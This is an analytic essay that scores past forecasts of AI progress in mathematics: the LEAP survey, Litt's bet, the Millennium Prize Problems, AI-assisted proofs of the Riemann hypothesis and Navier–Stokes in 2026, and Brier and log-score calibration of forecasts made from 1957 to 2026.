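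Experience with formalisation thus helped people such as Hales to estimate human labour, but not to predict when machines would take over. Even the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. They later completed a step marked "weeks" in just over two hours. The model had probably learned to estimate such work from people's accounts of how long it took them.

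## Forecasts of AI solving open problems, 2024 to 2026

The work needed to solve an open problem is harder to estimate than the work needed to formalise a known proof, because there is no proof to measure. For the hardest problems, mathematicians may have little idea what a proof would look like. Between 2024 and early 2026, many people still put dates and probabilities on AI solving open problems, most often the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved two of those in the autumn of 2026, years earlier than most of these forecasters had expected.

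### The expert panel's question

LEAP is a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and will run for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, but it has no separate group of mathematicians.

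In the second round, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost identical to the experts'. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less. If the median probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in mid-2038.

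The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains two definitions that matter for scoring. AI has assisted substantially if five mathematicians in the field would agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the work probably could not have been done without it. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution under its two-year rule.

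### How one superforecaster reasoned

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, said he started with the fine print when answering the question. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute had to approve it almost as soon as the two-year wait ended. The institute had taken seven years to approve the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved so far. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance of a "yes" by the end of 2027. He found this detail "super satisfying" because it let him give an extreme probability that would help his Brier score.

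History suggested that solutions were rare. Mayland reckoned that the seven problems had existed for about a century on average, and people had solved one. That is one solution in 700 problem-years, so with six problems left, the chance of a solution in any five-year period is about

$$1 - e^{-5 \times 6/700} \approx 4\%.$$

He did not do this calculation himself, but it shows how much of his 40% forecast for 2030 came from his expectations about AI.

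He was unsure whether benchmarks were relevant. FrontierMath's Tier 4 seemed to him a little closer to the Millennium problems than the IMO did, but the Millennium problems had needed deep thought over very long periods. He also cautioned that his own sense of the difficulty might mislead him, because machines can be good at things people find hard.

The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He then imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked why. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress, because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI would not get worse. He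 settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Hassabis turned out to be right about the problem and only a couple of months early, though it was OpenAI that announced the solution.

Mayland's 2% will probably count as an excellent forecast. Nobody published a solution by the end of 2025, so the question for 2027 should resolve "no", giving him a log score of 0.03 bits and the median expert 0.15 (lower is better). If the question had been only about the mathematics, without the two-year rule, the same answers would have scored 5.6 and 3.3 bits. Many of the experts seem to have overlooked that rule, since it left almost no chance of a "yes" and their median forecast was 10%. If so, their 20% for 2030 was probably also a forecast about the mathematics, and it was much too low.

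### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be writing papers as good as the year's best by 2030. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, equivalent to a 25% chance that AI would succeed. Besiroglu, who bet on AI this time, had offered in 2022 to bet against rapid AI progress.

Under the terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the best models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers that meet the 2025 standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal. They get no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, an estimate of what such a paper costs when a human writes it. Litt, the judge, also required that the models be able to do this regularly, so one lucky counterexample to a famous conjecture would not be enough.

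In an interview with Epoch AI after the 2025 IMO, Litt explained why he doubted that AI would soon do good mathematical research. He thought the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem. He also said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, and that serious research usually takes at least that long. He didn't think mathematics was special in this respect, and expected models to do good research once they could manage software projects of that length.

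Litt also described how mathematicians play with examples of a new object for months until they develop intuitions about it. A model can look up the paper that defines the object, but he thought it could not learn to work with the object in this way without further training. When he asked models for ideas about deep open problems, their answers were almost always nonsense. He had not yet seen a model come up with an interesting definition or a new technique.

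Litt put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%, an estimate that progress in AI had hardly changed. He considered the hypothesis more approachable than some of the other Millennium problems because mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. André Weil's proofs of that statement gave some idea of what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should look like, but several of their steps make no sense for whole numbers. Litt predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously in the next ten years, and that people and machines together would solve at most one.

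These observations about the models of 2025 were mostly accurate, but they were weak evidence of what models would be able to do in 2030, because almost every item on the list was something models could not yet do and Litt had no estimate of how quickly that would change. He acknowledged this, saying that his trend line came "primarily" from vibes.

In early 2026 Litt wrote of his bet with Besiroglu, "I now expect to lose this bet", in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He had gradually shortened his timelines over the past year, but he also admitted that he had misjudged what existing models could do, though he thought this misjudgment had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. By April 2026 the Manifold market price implied a 63% chance that Besiroglu would win.

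### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too optimistic. In 2024, Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged both forecasts false. She found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI, but warned that people who make bold short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists.

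Clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of July 2025. Seventy-three people had made forecasts, and the community's estimate was 1%. A low probability was right for so short a period.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came closer than McLaughlin. In July 2025 he said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called this "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few who predicted what happened in mathematics. Schmidt's forecast was vague, but on most readings it was off by only a few months. An OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by his deadline, and the Navier–Stokes solution came two months later.

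People with a commercial interest in AI did not always forecast early dates. *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* transcribes a conversation between Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of the AI mathematics company Harmonic, who guessed 2028 or 2029 for a Millennium problem. Traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a later average date of March 2034.

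| Forecaster | Made | Forecast for a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan McLaughlin | 2024 | 60% in 2025 |
| Harmonic's founders | 2024 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | 31% by the end of 2029 |
| LEAP experts (median) | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Daniel Litt | After the 2025 IMO | None solved autonomously within ten years |

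Todd calls his own 7% forecast "woefully off". But if he was answering LEAP's question, the two-year rule will make the forecast look good.

### First Proof and Cotra's forecasts

The first good test on research mathematics came in early 2026. First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, published ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove larger theorems. The lemmas came from the team's unreleased papers, so no model could have seen the proofs. Anyone could submit solutions for a week.

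According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model seemed to prove five of the ten problems and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together they solved about eight, at least partially. Litt said this was more than he had expected, and the results prompted his essay updating his views. He also complained that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", where a serious mistake could be hidden in the middle of a tedious calculation.

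The best public models had proved only two of the lemmas in the team's own tests. Groups that combined several models proved one more. Some of the gap may have come from help from the companies' mathematicians, although Google said there had been none. For the second round, the organisers decided to run any unreleased models themselves. If the gap was real, forecasts based on public models started from too low a level.

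Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the 2026 IMO came true in July. That January, she had also given about a 20% chance to a harder milestone, that AI would write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

Cotra scored both forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal checkers had accepted, and she was ready to declare the 20% milestone reached. Several people objected that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra accepted that this made the result ambiguous, but she considered the forecast beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

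Her ten forecasts also covered video games, game design, film-making and organising events. She estimated that, overall, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics clearly ahead of the rest. She thought the choice of tasks explained part of the error, because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. In January, several people whose judgement she respected had told her that her forecasts were probably too optimistic.

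### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem about them is, roughly, whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution the next day, as Buckmaster recalls in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026). He compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

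OpenAI described the solution as AI-generated. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the announcement started a debate over who deserved credit and how much people and machines had each contributed.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called that day arguably the most earth-shattering in the history of mathematics, but wondered six weeks later whether he would have to name a different day.

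Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the manuscripts covered only about 9% of them. Terence Tao's *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from the same month, says that mathematics has entered an era of "proof abundance", in which people with no special expertise can increasingly get AI to solve problems that used to seem difficult. It also says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computing.

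Even a 9% success rate counts against most of the forecasts. LEAP asked its experts whether AI would help solve at least one of six famous problems. A system that fails on nine problems out of ten can still help solve one of them if someone tries it on all six and keeps trying with better models.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

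$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and extends to nearly all complex numbers $s$. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some easy cases, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part is always exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, then a standard formula gives the number of primes up to $x$ with an error of roughly $x^\theta$ at most.

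*Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. One of the October manuscripts was on a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which requires only that the real parts of these zeros not exceed some number $\theta$ below 1. By 19 November, AI had proved this with $\theta = 7/8$. For $x = 10^{16}$, this limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ to about $10^{14}$, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about $10^8$.

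In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner guest asking how long it would be until AI proved the full hypothesis, and suggesting "several more years". Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He woke up the next morning to the news that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved it.

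The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within days. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it was correct.

Alpöge's own account, reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a collaboration in which Claude did more and more of the work. The starting point was an argument by Sergei Stepanov for the finite-field version of the problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but $M$ times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions $N$ satisfies

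$$N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

Repeated zeros are easy to detect in a polynomial because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the argument seems to have no equivalent for them. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed using a long chain of "theta lifts", operations from another part of number theory, in place of the repeated zeros. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

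Litt was right that the finite-field theorem would suggest an approach, though the successful argument developed from Stepanov's proof rather than Weil's. He underestimated how soon someone would find the missing steps. Alpöge's timeline puts 41 days between an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method on 6 October and the finished proof on 16 November.

### Why Metaculus was so late

In November 2025, the 21 forecasters on a Metaculus question about the Riemann hypothesis gave a median date of December 2059. Mowshowitz reports that a Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and was 2035 just before the announcement.

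He considers it slightly unfair to treat these as up-to-date predictions. People who forecast on a platform seldom return to revise their answers, and old answers can still affect the published median. Suppose 60 people gave dates after 2040 last year and never came back, while 40 others now expect a proof by 2028. If all the answers count equally, the median is still after 2040, although every recent answer is 2028 or earlier. Forecasters also have little reason to keep checking a question that may stay open for decades.

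Medians are harder to interpret when a question has few forecasters. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of June 2035 in November 2025, with 20 forecasters. By June 2026 the median was six months later, December 2035, with 17 forecasters. AI had made a great deal of progress in mathematics in those months, so the later date may only reflect which forecasters had left.

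People who were paying attention were surprised too, so stale answers can't be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz himself assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but much later than 2026. Someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, and it answered 0.05%, adding that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. That forecast scores 11 bits, far worse than any human forecast described here. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that an existing proof had prompted the question.

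Häggström writes that, a month before the announcement, Tao had suggested 2050. His source is another person's post on X, so it is unclear whether Tao meant this as a forecast or exactly what it was about. In his slides from that month, Tao stresses both how much AI can now solve and how much it can't, which supports a more cautious reading. gentic.news' *Terence Tao on AI and Mathematics* also quotes him as suggesting earlier in 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved by "a collaboration we can't yet imagine" between people and AI. He gave no date, but this is a fair description of what happened.

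Some commentators concluded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. That suspicion is reasonable for any single success, since AI companies try many problems and announce the ones they solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this case was different because people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland had said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Experts who believed that only an extremely powerful AI could prove the hypothesis had to forecast a late proof if they expected such an AI to take a long time to arrive.

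### What counts as AI solving a problem

Only some of these forecasts depend on how much of the work humans did. LEAP's wording covers assistance, so Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof should not prevent a "yes". The Metaculus question with 17 forecasters requires an AI "operating independently", and Alpöge did not leave Claude to work alone. Navier–Stokes is a better candidate for that question, depending on how the dispute over credit is settled.

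That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Reviewing a proof of the original length would have been daunting, since Häggström puts the AI's written explanation at more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct, but a journal also has to find people to read it. The requirement was a sensible way to exclude false claims in 2024, but it now adds a delay unrelated to whether the AI succeeded.

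LEAP's question for 2030 depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute in the same way. If a journal publishes one of the solutions in 2027, the institute can't accept it before 2029, which leaves less than two years for a decision before the deadline. If the institute takes as long as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, the question will resolve "no" and the experts' 20% forecast will look well judged.

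Litt's bet also requires autonomy, along with number theory, a limited budget and regular success. He had joked to Epoch AI that a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis has probably exceeded the requirement for regular success. This proof does not settle the bet because Alpöge provided guidance, and its computing cost isn't public. The October manuscripts, most of which needed only one prompt, are stronger evidence that Litt will lose.

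### The jump in the odds on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that it would be answered in September 2072. In June 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine, separately or working together".

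Fortnow gave his reasons in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Proving that P and NP are different requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody would think of. The only general method people have for dealing with all fast algorithms is to simulate them, and a theorem shows that simulation alone cannot settle the question. Fortnow saw no workable approach and thought even much simpler questions of this kind were out of reach.

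One reader objected that the need to rule out infinitely many algorithms isn't decisive, since Turing did this in his short proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The same reader suggested that a proof might combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics. No human has mastered all of them, but an AI might.

Three results that autumn weakened Fortnow's case. In late October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, as Computational Complexity (2026) reported. Under this widely used assumption, the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the number of variables.

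On 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different, a conjecture that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign:

$$\det A = \sum_{\sigma} \operatorname{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}, \qquad \operatorname{perm} A = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}.$$

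The signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows only like a power of $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least about $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ of these operations, where $c$ is a constant. This eventually exceeds any power $n^k = e^{k \log n}$, because $(\log n)^{4/3}$ grows faster than $\log n$.

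The next day OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows like $n^{9/4}$. Aaronson was surprised by the proof that no faster method is possible. He writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Within about a week, the price of a real-money contract on an answer to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5%, or odds of 19 to 1 against, to more than 50%. If 5% had been right, the news could justify that rise only if it were at least 19 times as likely when an answer comes before 2028 as when it doesn't.

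The old price was probably too low, and Mowshowitz agrees. He had not known that the market existed, which suggests that few people were correcting its price. If the right figure had been 15%, the news would need to be only about six times as likely if the market resolves yes as if it resolves no to justify the jump. He still calls the jump an overreaction. He thinks the 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 is too high, but that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

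Part of Fortnow's objection also holds. The results on the permanent and on multiplying grids concern methods built from arithmetic operations, while P versus NP covers any operation a computer can perform on the digits. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis even points the other way, because it means that some hard problems are easier than most researchers believed. The contract pays out whichever answer is right, so its traders do not need to predict which.

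## The record scored: calibration and direction of error

The table below lists twenty forecasts made between 1957 and January 2026 that now have outcomes, including some that were right and some that expected faster progress than there was. Dates are scored by the horizon ratio (H), and probabilities by the Brier score (B) and the log score in bits (L). "Too late" means that the forecaster expected less progress than there was, by naming a later date, predicting a lower benchmark score, or giving a low probability to an event that then happened.

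| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Important new theorem by 1967 | 1996 (Robbins conjecture) | Too early | H 3.9 |
| 2016 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | AI matches the best Putnam entrants in 2050 | December 2025 | Too late | H 0.28 |
| 2019 | Szegedy | Computers match the best mathematicians by 2029 | 2026, on most readings | Slightly too late | H about 0.7 |
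| August 2021 | Hypermind | 52% on MATH in June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | Too late | H about 0.23 |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% on IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too late | B 0.85, L 3.6 |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% on the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too late | B 0.71, L 2.6 at most |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | 73% on MATH in June 2023 | 69.6% | Slightly too early | 41st percentile |
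| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% on IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too late | B 0.95, L 5.4 |
| October 2022 | XPT domain experts | 8.6% on the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too late | B 0.84, L 3.5 |
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | MATH score in 2024 | A result they had given 9.3% | Too late | L 3.4 |
| October 2022 | XPT domain experts | MATH score in 2024 | A result they had given 21.4% | Too late | L 2.2 |
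| 2024 | McLaughlin | 60% on a Millennium problem in 2025 | None solved | Too early | B 0.36, L 1.3 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | Long-standing problem solved in 2054 | September 2026 | Too late | H 0.06 |
| From late 2024 | AI Digest respondents | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right | 0.7 points off |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Millennium problem in about 18 months | About 20 months, by OpenAI | Slightly too early | H 1.1 |
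| By July 2025 | Metaculus | 1% on a Millennium problem by July 2025 | None solved | About right | B 0.0001, L 0.01 |
| July 2025 | Manifold | 38% on IMO gold that month | Gold | Too late | B 0.38, L 1.4 |
| Summer 2025 | LEAP experts | 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030 | Passed by September 2026 | Too late | H 0.2 at most |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis settled in December 2059 | November 2026 | Too late | H 0.03 |
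| January 2026 | Cotra | 80% on the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Solved in July 2026 | About right | B 0.04, L 0.3 |

Thirteen forecasts were too late, four were too early and three were about right. Steinhardt's and Hassabis's forecasts were only slightly too early. These proportions depend on which forecasts went into the table, so they don't measure how forecasters behave in general.

Some outcomes are also debatable. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft strategy for Dutch mathematics, lists the unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis as resolved "with substantial help from AI systems". The question put to AI researchers about a long-standing problem required a solution without further human input, so these results may not count. Even if AI did not meet that requirement until the end of 2027,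 the horizon ratio for the 2024 survey would rise only from 0.06 to 0.10.

### The forecasts of Olympiad gold

IMO gold by 2025 is the best event for comparing forecasters, because four of them gave it a probability in 2022. For the superforecasters, the two scores are

$$B = (0.023 - 1)^2 = 0.95, \qquad L = -\log_2 0.023 = 5.4 \text{ bits}.$$

A forecast of 50% would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1 bit, so none of the four did well. About a week before the contest, Manifold's traders also did worse than a 50% forecast would have. Over many questions, calibrated forecasts can still score much better than always answering 50%. If the events to which Christiano gives 8% happen 8% of the time, his average Brier score on them is 0.07.

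Both rules rank Yudkowsky first, then the domain experts, Christiano and the superforecasters. On the Brier score, the superforecasters did only about a third worse than Yudkowsky. On the log score, they were 2.8 bits behind because he had given the event seven times as much probability. The experts' narrow lead over Christiano means little. Christiano's 8% covered four contests, and the first had passed without a gold by the time the XPT ended. If he thought a gold was equally likely at each contest, his figure for the other three was about 6%, but he also had stricter conditions in mind.

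The superforecasters had little to gain from going so low. Without a gold medal, their Brier score would have been 0.0005 and the experts' 0.0074. The lower of two forecasts has the better expected Brier score only when the true probability is below their midpoint, here

$$p < \frac{0.023 + 0.086}{2} \approx 5.5\%.$$

The superforecasters' answer was therefore better if the true chance of gold, as of October 2022, was below 5.5%. A single gold medal makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

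The same people's median dates, 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters, look less bad. Hadshar reports that XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. Measured from that date to the middle of each median year, the horizon ratios are about 0.35 for the experts and 0.2 for the superforecasters.

### How far off the dates were

Counting those two, the nine horizon ratios for forecasts made since 2016 have a median of 0.23, meaning that the typical event came after about a quarter of the expected wait.

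A forecast's error can look quite different when measured as a ratio rather than in years. Simon and Newell were off by 29 years, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were off by about 28. But Simon and Newell had expected to wait 10 years and the researchers 29, so Simon and Newell were wrong by a factor of about 4 and the researchers by a factor of about 17.

Szegedy's 2020 forecast had one of the best ratios, though it rested on one of the crudest arguments. As Yang-Hui He recalls it, Szegedy argued that since computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should do so at proving theorems by 2030. People in Yang-Hui He's circle took this for a joke because there were only two data points. The success was partly luck, since the same two decades could just as well have given a date in the late 2030s, but Szegedy did at least assume that machines would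 keep overtaking people.

### Events that happen early are scored early

Counting errors before all the forecast dates have passed overrepresents forecasts that were too late. If an event forecast for 2054 happens in 2026, the forecast is immediately known to be too late. But a forecast of 2028 can't be scored as too early until 2028 has passed without the event.

This effect can be large. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated problems a median wait of 20 years, and that an unsolved problem is equally likely to fall in any year. The share solved within $t$ years is

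$$1 - 2^{-t/20},$$

which is 16% after five years. An observer who then scores the 16 solved problems will find that the forecaster was too late on every one, with an average horizon ratio of 0.12. AI researchers' 2023 forecasts for publishable theorems and long-standing problems had ratios of 0.14 and 0.11, about the same as this forecaster, who has made no mistake at all.

To avoid this, an observer has to fix the list of events in advance and include those that have not happened. The 2023 survey allows a small test of this kind. It covered three mathematical tasks, and AI had arguably done all three by October 2026. Under the same simple curve, the median waits of 10, 22 and 27 years imply chances of about 19%, 9% and 7% that each would happen within three years. If the tasks were unrelated, the chance of all three would be about 1 in 800. If a single advance would bring them all, it could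 be as high as 7%. Because no task on the list remains unfinished, early scoring does not explain why these forecasts look so bad.

Some optimistic forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Traders give better than even odds of an answer to P versus NP before 2028, a forecast that can't fail until the end of 2027. If such forecasts fail, a table drawn up in 2030 will have more entries marked "too early".

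Short deadlines have the opposite effect, because a forecast that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them all a year later. It graded 33 of its first 69 predictions as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Many of the misses came true later. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which counted as a miss in 2024 but has since happened.

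The way people collect forecasts matters as much, because it can change whether forecasters seem to have overestimated or underestimated AI in the same year. Dramatic failures are easy to remember, and in 2026 those are underestimates like 2.3% for IMO gold and 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Taylor instead gathered bold public statements about what AI would do in 2025. By her gradings, nine of the twelve overestimated AI, including a claim that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge (the best score she found was 37.2%). Forecasts about mathematics in 2025 from surveys and tournaments mostly underestimated AI.

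### Why the table is not a calibration curve

A calibration curve groups many forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. Eight rows of the table give a probability for a yes-or-no event. Five of these are at 16% or below, averaging 7%. Four of the five are for the same gold medal, which was won, and the other is for a Millennium solution by July 2025, which did not happen. A curve would show events forecast at 7% happening 80% of the time, because it would count the medal four times.

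The thirteen forecasts that were too late concern eight different outcomes, and even those outcomes share some causes. Most of the results from 2025 and 2026 came from general language models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath correlate strongly with scores on tests of programming and machine-learning research, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability.

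Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of observations. If the errors on $n$ outcomes have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average error is only as reliable as if it came from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes. For eight outcomes and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 3.3. Nobody knows the true correlation, and eight outcomes are too few to estimate it, but the record probably holds two or three independent pieces of evidence.

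Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026 are closer to a proper test, because she chose them in advance and spread them over five fields. In each field, she gave a probability of about 80% to an easier task and about 20% to a harder one. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in mid-August that AI had done, or probably done, three of the five easier tasks, and arguably one of the harder ones. Her probabilities imply about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of the year, so they look reasonable overall. The harder task that AI had arguably done was in mathematics, so her forecasts would look too cautious if judged on that field alone.

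### Which groups did better

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress across AI, not only in mathematics. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever the leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18, which is a horizon ratio between 1 and 3. Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.1 and 1.4. He ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, although it used the dates its authors thought most likely, which were earlier than their median estimates.

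Todd's ranking is less secure than the XPT's scores because the leaders did not all answer the same questions, and few of them gave probabilities. Some of their forecasts also missed by much more than his rule allows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Taylor judged this false in the relevant sense. The mathematics forecasts by Hassabis and Schmidt support Todd's view of industry leaders, since both were off by only a few months.

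The XPT allows a more controlled comparison because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group gave to the actual result on four questions about AI. One of these questions used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and another used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
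|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average | 9.7% (3.7 bits) | 24.6% (2.2 bits) |

The experts' forecasts were better on all four tests. If the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. The real factor is much smaller, because better language models raised the scores on all four tests.

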